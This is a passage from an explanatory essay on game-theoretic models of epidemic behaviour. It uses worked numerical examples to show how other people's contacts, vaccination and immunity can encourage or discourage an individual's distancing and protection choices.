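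With the better vaccine in the last row, people also take three partners, but too few people are susceptible for the infection to spread. The title of an earlier version of Talamàs and Vohra's paper, *Go Big or Go Home*, fits this result.

The example depends on a complementarity that Amini and Minca's isolation game doesn't have. In their game, a person who isolates is safe however dense the network becomes, and better protection never leaves the unvaccinated worse off. In the example, everyone ends up worse off only if people keep at least one contact and their remaining contacts would probably infect them anyway.

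### Rules and stronger protection

All of these reversals depend on people being free to increase their contacts. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the problem disappears if a planner can also limit activity. The planner then uses every available test and sets the limits so that extra contacts don't cancel the benefit. Toxvaerd reaches the same conclusion about a planner who controls exposure. Given a drug that reduces transmission, such a planner could always reproduce the old course of the epidemic while leaving people better off, so the drug can't lower the best achievable welfare.

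In the town where 30% are vaccinated, a rule could keep the same 53% of unvaccinated people at home. The average payoff among all unvaccinated people would then be 0.36, compared with 0.32 if everyone chose freely and 0.24 without the vaccine. But the rule would leave people with losses between 63 and 84, including Anna, worse off, because they would rather go out. The planner in these models also knows everybody's payoffs and can enforce any limit at no cost, which no health authority can do.

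Wider coverage with an effective vaccine needs no such rule, because people can't be more than fully active. In the ten-contact network, once about 61% of the population has the vaccine, the reproduction number stays below one even if everyone else lives normally. At 70% coverage, about 95% of the unvaccinated would go out, and 8% of the population would be newly infected, mostly through short chains of transmission from the initial cases.

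## When other people's contacts encourage one's own

In the isolation game of Amini and Minca, an evening out is worth the same to Anna however many other people go out. Their contacts affect her only by making infection more likely, which is why her contacts and theirs are substitutes. But Anna goes out to have dinner with friends. If they all stay at home, going out is no longer dangerous for her, but she also has no reason to do it.

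Other people's contacts can also make Anna's safer, if the people who go out are healthier than those she would otherwise meet. Other people's precautions can similarly encourage hers, because a precaution may do little for her when nobody around her takes any.

### The value of company

McAdams divides what people do into isolated activity, such as working online from home, public activity, such as going for a walk, and social activity, which needs other people. If Anna is well and keeps up a share y_A of her normal contact, her payoff from all three is:

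a₀ + a₁ × y_A + a₂ × y_A × A

A is other people's average availability. Sick people count as unavailable, and recovered people are fully available because they have no reason to distance. Suppose a₀ is 2, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 4. Full activity then adds 4.2 to the 2 that Anna gets at home if A is 0.8, but only 2.2 if A is 0.3. Better video calls would raise a₀ and lower a₂, so her choice would depend less on what others do.

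Most economic models of distancing, including those of Toxvaerd and of Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, have no such social term. McAdams objects that leaving it out decides the strategic question in advance, because if other people's activity affects Anna only through infection risk, it can only harm her and discourage her from going out. Economists understand games of this kind well and can explain their lessons easily, so he worries that the lessons will shape policy even where they don't apply. With social benefits, compliance with a stay-at-home recommendation can encourage further compliance, because there is less to go out for as businesses close and colleagues stay away from the office.

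Some activities become more valuable when other people stay away. Essential workers' work is more valuable when their colleagues are absent, and many people prefer a half-empty gym. In these cases, other people's absence encourages Anna to go out, which adds to the substitution that infection risk already causes.

### Weighing company against infection

Dasaratha adds social benefits to his model of day-to-day activity, which makes it possible to say exactly when they outweigh the risk. As before, S, I and R are the susceptible, infectious and immune shares of the population, and D stands for the danger, Cβ × SI/(S + I). People who have not recovered choose activity y, and immune people choose y_R. Anna's payoff is now:

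y_A − a(y_A)² + b × y_A × [(S + I)y + R × y_R] − D × y_A × y

The square brackets contain the average activity in the population, and b measures how much Anna values it. (It has to be below 2a, or people would spur one another on without limit.) Suppose that everyone else who has not recovered raises their activity by one unit. Each unit of Anna's own activity then brings her b(S + I) more in company and D more in expected harm. Other people's activity therefore encourages hers if

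b(S + I) > Cβ × SI/(S + I)

and discourages it if the inequality is reversed.

For example, suppose 2a is 1, b is 0.4, Cβ is 20 and a fifth of the town is immune. The left side is then 0.32. When 1% of the town is infectious, the right side is about 0.20, and if the others raise their activity by 0.1, Anna's best response rises by about 0.012. When 5% is infectious, the right side is about 0.94, and the same increase lowers her best response by about 0.062. The effect changes sign when about 1.6% of the town is infectious. When her friends go out more, Anna therefore goes out a little more at the start of an outbreak and less near its peak.

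Social benefits also give immune people a new role. In Dasaratha's baseline model, it makes no difference to Anna how often they go out. Here they are company that cannot infect her. Solving the conditions for Anna's best activity and for that of an immune person together gives:

y = 2a / [2a(2a − b) + D(2a − bR)]

(The solution printed in the paper has 2a − b where these conditions give 2a − bR. The correction moves some thresholds but leaves Dasaratha's qualitative results standing.)

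The denominator multiplies the danger by 2a − bR, which shrinks as the immune group grows. Suppose that 5% of the town is infectious and a campaign raises the immune share from 20% to 50% by vaccinating susceptible people. Those who are still susceptible become 11% more active even before prevalence falls. Without social benefits, they would become only 2% more active, and only because each of them is now slightly more likely to be infected already. So other people's immunity can encourage Anna's contacts even when she is no less likely to meet an infectious person.

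Because of this extra activity, the campaign immediately reduces the rate of new infections by only 26%, compared with 38% in the same town without social benefits.

Social benefits also make people react more strongly when meetings become safer. As in the baseline model, a small reduction in transmission increases new infections if people have cut their activity to less than half its normal level, but with social benefits they reach that point at a lower level of danger. When 5% of the town is infectious and 20% is immune, people keep 41% of their normal activity with social benefits and 52% without them. A mask rule that makes each meeting a third less likely to transmit the infection would then raise new infections by 3% with social benefits and reduce them by 5% without them.

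### One equilibrium today, several possible epidemics

McAdams proves that two equilibria can't exist at any single moment in his model, even when choices are complements. Complements can produce two equilibria in other settings, as with the messaging app that Anna and Ben each install only if the other does.

Write N for the share of people who have not yet been sick, R for the share who have recovered from the illness, and K for the harm Anna expects if she and everyone else who has not been sick are fully active. If the others choose activity y, her gain from full activity compared with staying at home is:

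a₁ + a₂R + (a₂N − K) × y

Contacts are complements when a₂N is larger than K. But no term in the expression is then negative, so Anna gains from going out even if y is zero. If the others stay at home, she has no company, but she is in no danger and can still enjoy a walk. Going out is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it is her best choice whatever the others do.

If a₁ = 1, a₂ = 4, K = 3 and nobody is sick or recovered yet, a person's gain from going out rises from 1 to 2 as the others go from isolation to full activity, so she goes out whatever they do. With K = 6 instead, her gain falls from 1 to −1, so contacts are substitutes, and in equilibrium everyone keeps half of their normal contact.

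McAdams and Day (2024) reach a related conclusion about a leader who can order people to go out or to stay at home. When only people without symptoms transmit the disease, the leader never needs to order those who are not yet sick to go out, because they already want to go out whenever doing so would benefit one another. At other times, each wants to go out even though all would prefer that everyone stayed at home, and then an order to stay at home can help.

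The whole epidemic can still take more than one course, because K depends on the future. Falling ill is worse for Anna if she would otherwise have spent those weeks in a lively town, and immunity benefits her more if she will have company afterwards. How people expect others to behave next month therefore affects what they do today. To find every equilibrium, McAdams starts from each possible state of the epidemic on the day a vaccine arrives and calculates backwards to the first cases. More than one final state may lead back to the same beginning. A political leader could then change the epidemic's course just by changing what people expect.

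### Going out at the same time

The argument for a single equilibrium at each moment holds only if going out is safe when others stay home. That condition fails if infectious people go out regardless.

McAdams, Song and Zou (2023), in *Equilibrium social activity during an epidemic*, analyse a disease of this kind, with untreatable tuberculosis in mind. In the simplest version of their model, infected people know that they are infected, stay infectious for life and don't die of the disease. Further contacts can't harm them, so they always go out. People die of other causes at rate r, and susceptible newborns replace them. Going out brings a payoff of b₁ + b₂A, where A is now the share of the population that is out, and staying at home brings zero. Being infected lowers a person's payoff by d per unit of time.

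An active susceptible person becomes infected at rate βI. Write H for the resulting fall in that person's expected lifetime payoff. Going out is worthwhile if

b₁ + b₂A > βI × H

When other susceptible people go out, A rises but the right side stays the same, because it depends on the infected people, who are out anyway. Susceptible people's contacts are therefore complements at a given moment.

Without social benefits (b₂ = 0), the epidemic has a single equilibrium path. If the disease is severe enough for people to distance at all, everyone is active until prevalence reaches b₁r/(β(d − b₁)). From then on, just enough susceptible people stay at home to keep prevalence constant. Susceptible people are then indifferent between going out and staying in, so the rest of their lives is worth no more to them than if they spent it entirely at home.

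McAdams and colleagues prove that, with social benefits, there are always many equilibrium paths if d exceeds β(b₁ + b₂)/(β − r). There is only one steady state, but on other paths the epidemic never settles. Susceptible people may all go out for a while, all stay at home until prevalence has dropped, and then all go out again.

One can work through an example with parameters from their illustrations (β = 1, r = 0.1, b₁ = 3 and d = 12) and b₂ set at 5. The severity threshold is then 8.9, so the disease counts as severe. In the steady state, 4.5% of people are infected and about 10% of susceptible people are out at any moment. Now suppose that susceptible people go out just as often, but all at the same time, in short bursts that leave prevalence almost constant. A susceptible person then faces these payoffs per unit of time:

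| | Only infected people are out | Everyone is out |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of going out | 3.2 | 8 |
| Expected harm from infection | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Best choice | Stay at home | Go out |

Nobody wants to break the pattern. Susceptible people catch the infection at the same rate as in the steady state but have full company whenever they go out, so they are better off. Infected people do as well as in the steady state.

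Short bursts around any prevalence between 3.6% and 10% are also equilibria. So in this example, knowing everything about the disease and people's preferences would not be enough to predict how many people will be infected in the long run.

The improvement in people's lives is limited, however. With the best of these short-burst patterns, a newborn's expected lifetime payoff is b₂/β, or 5, against 80 in a world without the disease. The formulas imply that the ratio of the first payoff to the second is always below r/β, which equals 1/R₀ in this model. For a disease with an R₀ of 10, even perfect coordination of this kind would recover less than a tenth of what a disease-free life is worth compared with a life at home.

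The difference in infections can be much larger. In one numerical example from McAdams and colleagues, about 90% of the population is infected in the only steady state, compared with about 20% if people coordinate on short bursts. The disease in this example is below their severity threshold, so everyone remains fully active in the steady state.

Coordination also changes what a public health measure achieves. If better ventilation lowers β slightly, people in the steady state of a severe disease go out more, until prevalence is higher than before and a newborn's expected payoff returns to zero. Behavior also fully offsets the benefit in Toxvaerd's model of recurrent infection. In the best short-burst pattern, the payoff b₂/β rises when β falls, so part of the benefit lasts. Closing places where people socialize reduces this payoff by lowering b₂, but closing places that people use alone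 does not affect it.

McAdams and colleagues think it unrealistic for a whole population to alternate in this way, but point out that schools, workplaces and groups of friends routinely synchronize their activities. Office staff who all come in on Tuesdays and work from home on other days get more company per day of exposure than staff who each pick their own days.

### Who is left in the pool

Contacts can also be complements without social benefits, because uninfected people dilute the pool of partners in some models of AIDS. Kremer describes how this dilution can weaken when the risk of HIV rises. People with few partners cut back, while those with many may hardly change, so high-risk people make up more of the pool. Each remaining contact becomes more dangerous, which may lead more of the cautious people to leave.

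For example, suppose 900 people in a town have two partners a year, and 5% of them are infected. Another 100 have ten partners a year, and 40% of them are infected. Mixing is proportionate.

| Partners per year in the cautious group | Chance that a new partner is infected |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 0 | 40% |

Suppose Anna belongs to the cautious group, whose members want a second partner only if the chance that a new partner is infected is below 20%. She wants two partners if the others in her group have two, but is content with one if they have one. Either pattern can sustain itself, at least as long as the infection rates within the two groups stay the same.

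Those rates will change, possibly for the worse. Under proportionate mixing, the reproduction number is proportional to the average squared number of partners divided by the average number of partners. If the cautious group goes from two partners to one, the average for the whole town falls by about a third, from 2.8 to 1.9. But the ratio rises from 4.9 to 5.7, and the reproduction number rises with it by 18%, because the most active people now meet one another more often.

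Kremer concludes that this positive feedback may produce several steady states and that early public health efforts may help a society reach a better one. In the example, such efforts would have to reach the people with ten partners. A campaign that frightened only the cautious group would protect its members but speed up transmission among everyone else.

McAdams and colleagues mention another complementarity, from research on AIDS. In Philipson and Posner's 1993 model, two people who meet have contact only if both agree. When other people are more willing, Anna can expect more benefit from looking for a partner, but she also runs more risk.

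### Crowds and the contact ratio

The partner pool is an example of a more general pattern. In *Equilibrium, Efficiency, and Epidemics in a Game-Theoretic Model of Public Avoidance*, the economist Frederick Chen (2011) studied this pattern for people who avoid public places during an epidemic. He reported that the number of equilibria depends on the contact function, which describes how often people encounter one another in public. When there are several equilibria, the severity of the epidemic and people's welfare depend on which one they play.

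*A mathematical analysis of public avoidance behavior during epidemics using game theory* (2012) gives the details, which depend on the contact ratio, the contact rate divided by the number of people out in public. In an example town, there are 100 infected people, who go out whatever happens, and 900 susceptible people. If everyone is out, each person has ten contacts. The table shows how many infected people Anna would meet on an outing under three assumptions about the contact rate in smaller crowds.

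| Contacts per person | Contact ratio as the crowd grows | Infected contacts if only infected people are out | Infected contacts if everyone is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten | Falls | 10 | 1 |
| Proportional to the crowd | Stays constant | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to the square of the crowd | Rises | 0.1 | 1 |

When the contact ratio falls, other susceptible people who go out dilute the infected ones and make Anna's outing safer, so contacts are complements. If an outing is worth 5 to her and each infected contact lowers her payoff by 1, she goes out only if the others do. Chen finds that this case can have several equilibria and that people avoid public places too much, because a healthy person who stays at home ignores the fact that this makes outings riskier for others. In the isolation game, by contrast, a planner wants more people to stay at home.

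When the contact ratio rises, a bigger crowd makes going out more dangerous. Contacts are then substitutes, the equilibrium is unique, and people avoid public places too little. With a constant ratio, Anna's risk depends on how many infected people are out, not on how many susceptible people are. The equilibrium is again unique, and Chen shows it is also the best outcome for society.

*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) finds the same agreement between individual and social interests in a game that unfolds over time. It also assumes a constant contact ratio and no social benefits. Infection is permanent, people know whether they are infected, and a vaccine ends the epidemic on a fixed date. In the only equilibrium, people live normally at first, and then all susceptible people isolate completely until the vaccine arrives. They never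 isolate if the risk is low enough, and they isolate from the start if it is high enough. In one example, 2% of people are infected at the beginning and isolation starts when about 32% are.

This starting point is also socially optimal. If Anna avoids an infection just before the others isolate, she protects nobody else, because they will soon be out of reach. Her own gain from isolating slightly earlier is therefore the whole gain to society. Olson and Reluga say the general question of when epidemic games have a single equilibrium is still unresolved.

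Chen's constant ratio corresponds to quadratic matching, and a fixed number of contacts to proportionate mixing. Complements should therefore be more common among people looking for a partner or a dinner guest than among commuters. The dilution argument also assumes that the people who join the crowd know they are uninfected. If many infections cause no symptoms, some of these people will be infected without knowing it.

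### Protection that pays only if others are protected

The same question arises about how other people's protection affects Anna's own. McAdams distinguishes avoidance, or having fewer contacts, from vigilance, or taking precautions such as wearing a mask during the contacts one has. He expects one person's vigilance always to substitute for another's, and vigilance and avoidance to substitute for each other. This is plausible at any one moment, because a mask removes a share of the current risk, and that risk is smaller when others are more careful.

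Over a whole epidemic, however, weak protection can become more worthwhile as others adopt it, while complete protection only becomes less worthwhile. Lelarge found this pattern for malware.

*Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) draws a related distinction between vaccination and airport security. In its model, harm can reach a person or organization directly or through a neighbour in the network. A perfect vaccine blocks both routes. An airport that screens its own passengers' luggage stops dangerous bags that enter there but remains exposed to bags on connecting flights from airports that don't screen.

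Let p be the chance of direct harm without protection, and let v be the chance that no harm arrives from neighbours. Someone without protection escapes harm with probability (1 − p)v. A perfect vaccine raises this to 1, and screening raises it to v. The gains are therefore:

vaccination: 1 − (1 − p)v

screening: v − (1 − p)v = pv

When more neighbours protect themselves, v rises. The gain from vaccination then falls, so one person's vaccination is a substitute for another's. But the gain from screening rises, because harm is less likely to come from elsewhere, so the airports' decisions are complements.

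Suppose that there are six neighbours, that p is 10%, and that each unprotected neighbour independently passes on harm with a probability of 10%. Then the reduction in risk is:

| Protected neighbours | Gain from vaccination | Gain from screening |
|---|---|---|
| None of six | 52 points | 5.3 points |
| Three of six | 34 points | 7.3 points |
| All six | 10 points | 10 points |

If vaccination costs as much as a 20-point risk, it is worthwhile until five of the six neighbours are vaccinated. The last person then prefers to rely on the others, which economists call free riding. If screening costs as much as an 8-point risk, no airport wants to be the only one to screen, but every airport wants to screen if all the others do. Everyone screening and nobody screening are therefore both equilibria for the seven airports. All of them are far better off when everyone screens, because each then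 has only the cost of screening and no risk, instead of a 52% risk when nobody screens.

Vaccination also appeals most to members of a network with many connections, while screening appeals most to those with few. If nobody else is protected, vaccination lowers the risk of a person with two neighbours by 27 points and that of a person with twenty by 89 points, whereas screening lowers the risk of an airport with two connections by 8 points and that of an airport with twenty by about 1 point. Hub airports therefore have the least reason to start screening, although they could do the most to protect others. Leduc and Momot likewise find that the two applications lead to very different patterns of investment. An authority that wants airports to screen may need to persuade or pay the hubs first, after which smaller airports may follow without being paid.

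Some precautions against infection are more useful when other people are careful too. If Anna shares a flat with three people who go to parties every night, wearing a mask at work won't help her much, because she will probably catch the infection at home. The mask becomes worth wearing if her flatmates become careful.

### How effective a vaccine has to be

Real vaccines are somewhere between these extremes, since they reduce the risk from every contact without removing it. Suppose that a person has ten contacts, that each would infect an unvaccinated person with probability h, and that the vaccine reduces this probability by a share e. The gain from vaccination is then:

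(1 − (1 − e)h)^10 − (1 − h)^10

As other people get vaccinated, h falls. This raises the gain from one's own vaccination if h starts above a certain turning point, and lowers it if h starts below.

| Reduction in risk per contact, e | Turning point for h | Total risk of an unvaccinated person at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 77% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 24% | 94% |
| 100% | None | Always substitutes |

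With a highly effective vaccine, other people's vaccination encourages Anna's only if she would almost certainly be infected if unvaccinated. In a milder epidemic, the more others get vaccinated, the less reason she has to do so, even if the vaccine is mediocre. Complementarity is most likely when precautions are weak, the disease is very contagious and people have many contacts, which are also the conditions for fatalism.

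### Links that carry tips and viruses

Larson (2013) models a network whose links carry both useful things, such as tips, and harmful ones, such as viruses. People choose both how well connected to be and how much to spend on security that blocks the viruses but lets the tips through.

In such a network, Ben's other contacts can make Anna more or less willing to see him. Suppose that, through Ben, each of his friends brings Anna tips worth 3 and an expected harm from infection of 2. Each new friend then makes an evening with Ben worth 1 more to her, so his contacts encourage her to see him. If the infection becomes more common and the expected harm rises to 5, each new friend makes the evening worth 2 less. If Ben then gets a vaccine that prevents four-fifths of the infections he would otherwise pass on, the harm falls to 1 and each new friend makes the evening worth 2 more.

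Ben's vaccine therefore makes him safer to meet and turns his other contacts from a reason for Anna to avoid him into a reason to see him. This effect has a limit, because a tip is worth little to her the second time she hears it. If she already hears most of the town's news from other friends, Ben's many contacts add few new tips, and even a small risk of infection may outweigh them.

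## Immunity that builds up over time

People in a real epidemic, unlike the players in Amini and Minca's isolation game, can change their behaviour as it unfolds, so other people's contacts can affect Anna's in another way. If her friends go out a lot this autumn, her own evenings out become riskier. But the friends who catch the infection will be immune by winter, and going out may then be safer for her than if they had all stayed at home.

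### Two seasons

Suppose an infection with an R₀ of 2 reaches the town in autumn and again in winter, starting from a few cases each time. People mix at random, and those who catch it in autumn are immune in winter. At the start of each season, everyone decides whether to live normally or isolate for the whole season. Getting infected lowers Anna's payoff by 100. Living normally raises it by 25 in autumn and by 50 in winter, when most parties take place. Everyone else lives normally in winter whatever happened in autumn, so only their autumn behaviour varies.

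If a fraction a of the town goes out in autumn, the reproduction number is 2a, and the final size equation gives an active person's risk of infection. The same equation gives the winter risk once the autumn cases are removed from the susceptible population.

| | 60% of others go out in autumn | 70% of others go out in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's risk in autumn if she goes out | 31% | 51% |
| Share of the town immune by winter | 19% | 36% |
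| Anna's risk in winter if she is still susceptible and goes out | 65% | 41% |
| Her gain from going out in autumn | 9 | −5 |
| Her gain from going out in winter, if still susceptible | −15 | 9 |

When more people go out in autumn, Anna stays at home in autumn but goes out in winter. Their autumn contacts are substitutes for her autumn contacts and complements to her winter contacts.

The autumn gains include the effects on winter. An autumn infection sets Anna back by less than 100 because it leaves her immune for the parties. In the first column, she would otherwise spend the winter at home, so immunity is worth 50 to her and the net loss from an autumn infection is also 50. In the second column, she would go out in winter even without immunity, so immunity is worth only 41 and the net loss rises to 59. She therefore has more reason to be careful in autumn when others are out, both because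 her risk is higher and because she is less likely to be infected later if she avoids infection now.

If 80% of the town went out in autumn, 51% would be immune by winter, just above the herd immunity threshold, so there would be no large winter outbreak. The benefit to Anna depends on whether the immunity lasts and whether the people she meets have it. If a new strain escapes it, or if the autumn outbreak missed her friends, her winter will be about as dangerous as before.

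### The individual's plan and the population's path

With more than two periods, Anna has to forecast how many people will be infectious in each week of the epidemic and plan her contacts for each week accordingly. This is again a mean-field game, but an equilibrium is now a path of behaviour over the whole epidemic that is each person's best plan when everyone else follows it too.

Researchers usually have to find such paths by computer. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found one with an exact formula. They use the SIR model and measure time in units of the length of an infection. Behaviour at any moment is a number k, equal to R₀ in normal life and lower when people distance. If Anna chooses k_A, distancing lowers her utility by (R₀ − k_A)² per unit of time, and an infection lowers it by C in total. Infections often have no symptoms, so she doesn't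 know whether she has already had one, and she bears the loss from distancing even if she is immune.

One can derive her best plan by asking what a slightly lower k_A gains her at a given moment. It helps only if she is still susceptible, which has probability s, the susceptible share of the population. In that case it lowers her infection rate in proportion to i, the infectious share. But avoiding an infection today saves C only if she doesn't catch it later. If s_f is the share of people who escape for good, someone who is still susceptible today escapes with probability s_f/s. The gain per unit of distancing is therefore

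s × i × C × (s_f/s) = C × s_f × i

The cost of the last unit of distancing is 2(R₀ − k_A). Setting the two equal, and noting that everyone chooses the same level, gives

R₀ − k = (C × s_f / 2) × i

At every moment, people distance in proportion to current prevalence. The susceptible share doesn't affect how much they distance, because two changes cancel. As immunity builds up, a person who is still susceptible becomes more likely to avoid infection permanently, which makes caution more worthwhile. But Anna also becomes less likely to still be susceptible.

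Schnyder and colleagues suggest that health authorities could teach this rule to the public, since people need to consider only how bad the infection is and how common it is now. The rule also justifies older models, such as Capasso and Serio's, which simply assumed this kind of caution. It is slightly less simple when comparing diseases than when following one epidemic over time, because s_f depends on C. People distance more when a disease is more harmful, and so more of them escape infection. Doubling the harm therefore more than doubles the distancing at a given prevalence.

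For a disease with an R₀ of 4, Schnyder and colleagues find that distancing makes little difference when C is below about 59. Between 59 and about 139, people distance briefly, which lowers the peak but hardly changes the total number of cases. Above 139, they distance long enough to reduce the total considerably. Cutting off all contact for the length of one infection costs R₀², or 16, in these units. If an infection lasts ten days, the two thresholds correspond to about five and twelve weeks of complete isolation.

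Even when infection is extremely costly, the population still reaches herd immunity through infection, because no vaccine arrives in time. Distancing can remove at most the overshoot, and it has a price. The formulas give the following burdens for very high C, as a percentage of the cost of one infection per person:

| | R₀ = 2 | R₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections if nobody distances | 80% | 98% |
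| Infections in equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of distancing in equilibrium | 8% | 20% |
| Total burden in equilibrium | 58% | 95% |

With an R₀ of 4, people avoid almost a quarter of all infections, but the burden of distancing cancels nearly the whole gain. Part of this burden comes from the assumption that immune people keep distancing because they don't know they are immune. Olson and Reluga object to this treatment of information and the form of the costs, which they call "mathematically convenient but conceptually debatable". The model also leaves out social benefits, which can produce several equilibrium paths.

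In the first model, Anna's infection rate depends on her own behaviour but not on how careful the infectious people around her are. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of infection depend on both and reaches the same main result, that distancing is proportional to the cost of infection and to prevalence. People distance more when the susceptible person has more control over whether a meeting transmits the infection, because their own care then does more to protect them.

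### Caution that peaks after the epidemic

If Anna knows that she hasn't been infected, the terms in the formula no longer cancel. Her probability of being susceptible stays at one, while her chance of never being infected keeps rising as others become immune. She should therefore be more careful at a given prevalence late in the epidemic than early on.

The simulations in *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* show this pattern. In that model, infectious people have no symptoms and behave like susceptible ones. Everyone else has left the game, so each player acts as if still susceptible. A player weighs the social loss from having less contact against the infection rate multiplied by r − U, where r is the loss from an infection and U is the total loss the player can expect from now on by staying susceptible. If U is close to r, the player gains almost nothing by avoiding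 an infection today.

At the start, prevalence is low and growing, collective immunity is months away, and anyone who wants to escape infection must keep up the effort for all that time. With the costs chosen for the simulations, many people would rather risk infection, which is a kind of fatalism. Shortly before the peak, the danger is still high, but other people have acquired enough immunity that a limited period of caution gives a good chance of escaping infection altogether. Effort is therefore greatest slightly after the peak and continues well beyond it, which the paper calls "reverse anticipation".

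The same paper examines how this works when people have different numbers of contacts. It uses a network built to match contact surveys, in which each person has between 2 and 100 contacts and well-connected people tend to know one another. As usual, those with the most contacts catch the infection early, and their immunity slows its spread among the rest. People with few contacts therefore become safe at a lower infection rate than they would in a network where everyone was like them. The tendency of similar people to meet one another weakens this protection, because more of the immune people's contacts are with each other.

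People's effort also depends on what they lose by distancing. When everyone loses the same amount, well-connected people protect themselves more because they face more danger. When people lose something for each contact they give up, effort can rise and then fall with the number of contacts. In networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, effort peaks at around six. With fewer contacts, the epidemic is too mild to justify much caution, and with many more, people would lose too much by being cautious.

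*Learning contact policies for SEIR epidemics on networks* (Wang, 2026) adds an incubation period to this game. People who catch the infection are first "exposed", meaning infected but not yet infectious. In the baseline version, exposed people go back to full contact because they no longer have an infection to avoid. This is harmless while they can't infect anyone, but it would do harm if they became infectious before their symptoms began, unless they also cared about protecting others.

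In the simulations, people have eight contacts on average, R₀ is 4, and the cost of distancing grows with the number of contacts. Times in the table are in multiples of the infectious period.

| Average incubation period | Time of the peak | Infectious at the peak | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 36% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 24% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 12% | 93.8% |

A longer incubation period makes the epidemic slower and flatter but slightly larger. If people never changed their behaviour, total infections would not depend on the incubation period, so the difference comes from how they respond. Wang attributes it to precautions that start later and are weaker. The weaker response matters more, because a later start alone would make little difference in a slower epidemic. When infections are spread over a longer time, prevalence is lower at any one moment, so people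 see less danger each week even though more of them eventually fall ill. Wang has mathematical arguments for the slower growth and the delay, but the weaker response is a result of the simulations. The largest difference in total infections is only about four percentage points.

### Protection in place and protection on the way

A vaccine due soon affects Anna much as approaching collective immunity does. She has to be careful for less time, so being careful is more worthwhile. Olson and Reluga's game shows this effect on its own, because only the vaccine ends the danger there.

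Suppose that an infection would cost Anna L, that isolating costs her c per week, and that she catches the infection at a constant rate h per week if she goes out. The vaccine is w weeks away. If she avoids an infection now and isolates until the vaccine comes, she still pays cw for the isolation, so the infection she avoids is worth only L − cw to her. Isolating this week is therefore worthwhile if

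h × (L − cw) > c

With L = 100, c = 3 and h = 5%, this holds when the vaccine is less than about 13 weeks away. If it is further away, her best plan is to live normally for now and isolate only for the last 13 weeks before it arrives. This matches Olson and Reluga's solution for constant risk. If she expected no vaccine, she would never isolate, because isolating would only postpone infection.

Compare a vaccine that is on its way with protection that her friends already have:

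| | Weekly risk if she goes out | Value of avoiding an infection now | Benefit of isolating this week | Cost of isolating this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 30 weeks | 5% | 26 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Vaccine in 10 weeks | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Vaccine in 10 weeks, and others' protection already halves her risk | 2.5% | 78 | 1.9 | 3 |

Anna goes out in the first case, isolates in the second and goes out again in the third. Existing protection makes each contact safer, which encourages her to keep her contacts. Future protection doesn't make today's contacts safer, but it makes staying uninfected until it arrives more valuable, so she has more reason to avoid contact. A vaccination campaign often has both effects at once. While Anna waits for her age group's turn, her friends' vaccinations make it safer to go out, but her own approaching appointment gives her a reason to stay home a little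 longer. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

In a full epidemic, prevalence changes and depends on what everyone does, but the direction of the effect is usually the same. Schnyder and colleagues, citing earlier work by Reluga and by Makris and Toxvaerd, note that distancing at any given time tends to be stronger the sooner people expect a vaccine. As a rough guide, they expect the date to matter when people would lose less by suppressing the infection until then than by catching it, which in their units means a wait shorter than C/R₀². If R₀ is 4 and C is 160, the vaccine would have to come within ten times the length of an infection. Their exact solution doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the epidemic is over before any vaccine arrives.

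How much distancing can help also depends on when the vaccine arrives. It helps little if the vaccine comes very early, because the infection has no time to become common, or very late, because isolating until then costs about as much as the infection. Olson and Reluga give the example of a community of 10,000 people that detects an outbreak at 20 cases. Cases initially double every week, an infection costs $1,000, and people will pay at most $10 a week to avoid it. Distancing then reduces the total burden significantly only if the vaccine arrives within 100 weeks, the time it takes for $10 a week to add up to the cost of an infection.

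### Choosing contacts and vaccination together

So far in this section, the vaccine has arrived on a fixed date for everyone. Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, let people decide at each moment both how much to socialize and how hard to pursue vaccination. The cost of vaccination is proportional to this effort, so there is no reason to stop halfway. A susceptible person makes the maximum effort whenever

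vaccine effectiveness × expected future cost of being susceptible > cost of vaccination

and otherwise makes none. The expected future cost shrinks as the end of the period approaches, since there is less time left in which to catch the infection. Liu and Dayanıklı prove that in equilibrium it crosses the threshold at most once. People pursue vaccination until a certain date and then stop, or they never begin. Their proof that an equilibrium exists requires a sufficiently short period and a vaccination cost below the cost of infection.

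Decisions about vaccination and socializing affect each other. In an 80-day simulation of three income groups, based partly on a survey in Illinois, people with low incomes have the highest vaccination costs. They stop pursuing vaccination earlier than the others and socialize less instead. When vaccination costs are equally low for everyone, all groups pursue it for longer, and the low-income group extends its effort most. People also socialize more, and fewer are infected.

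Cheap vaccination has two opposing effects on socializing. It makes staying uninfected until one is protected more valuable, which should make susceptible people more careful at a given level of danger, as with Anna's approaching appointment. But it also lowers the number of infectious people, which makes contact safer. In the simulation, the second effect is larger, so socializing increases.

When the guidelines ask infected people to cut their contacts to 60% of the normal level instead of 90%, the outbreak shrinks. Susceptible people then socialize more and don't pursue vaccination at all, because other people's precautions lower their risk.

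Liu and Dayanıklı also consider people who, until they are immune, find it distressing to follow the infection figures. These people pursue vaccination for longer, but they also socialize more, and slightly more of them are infected. This happens because, in the equations, the distress makes it unpleasant to remain susceptible, and both vaccination and recovery end it, so infection becomes less of a loss.

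### Relaxing too early

All these plans depend on knowing how far the epidemic has progressed. Immunity after infection is hard to observe, especially when many infections cause no symptoms. In *The social value of information in times of epidemics* (Marlats, Ménager and Baril-Tremblay, 2026), people know neither the true prevalence nor how dangerous the epidemic is. They observe only whether they have had symptoms themselves and update their beliefs from that. At each moment they compare the cost of isolating with the current expected cost of infection, without looking ahead.

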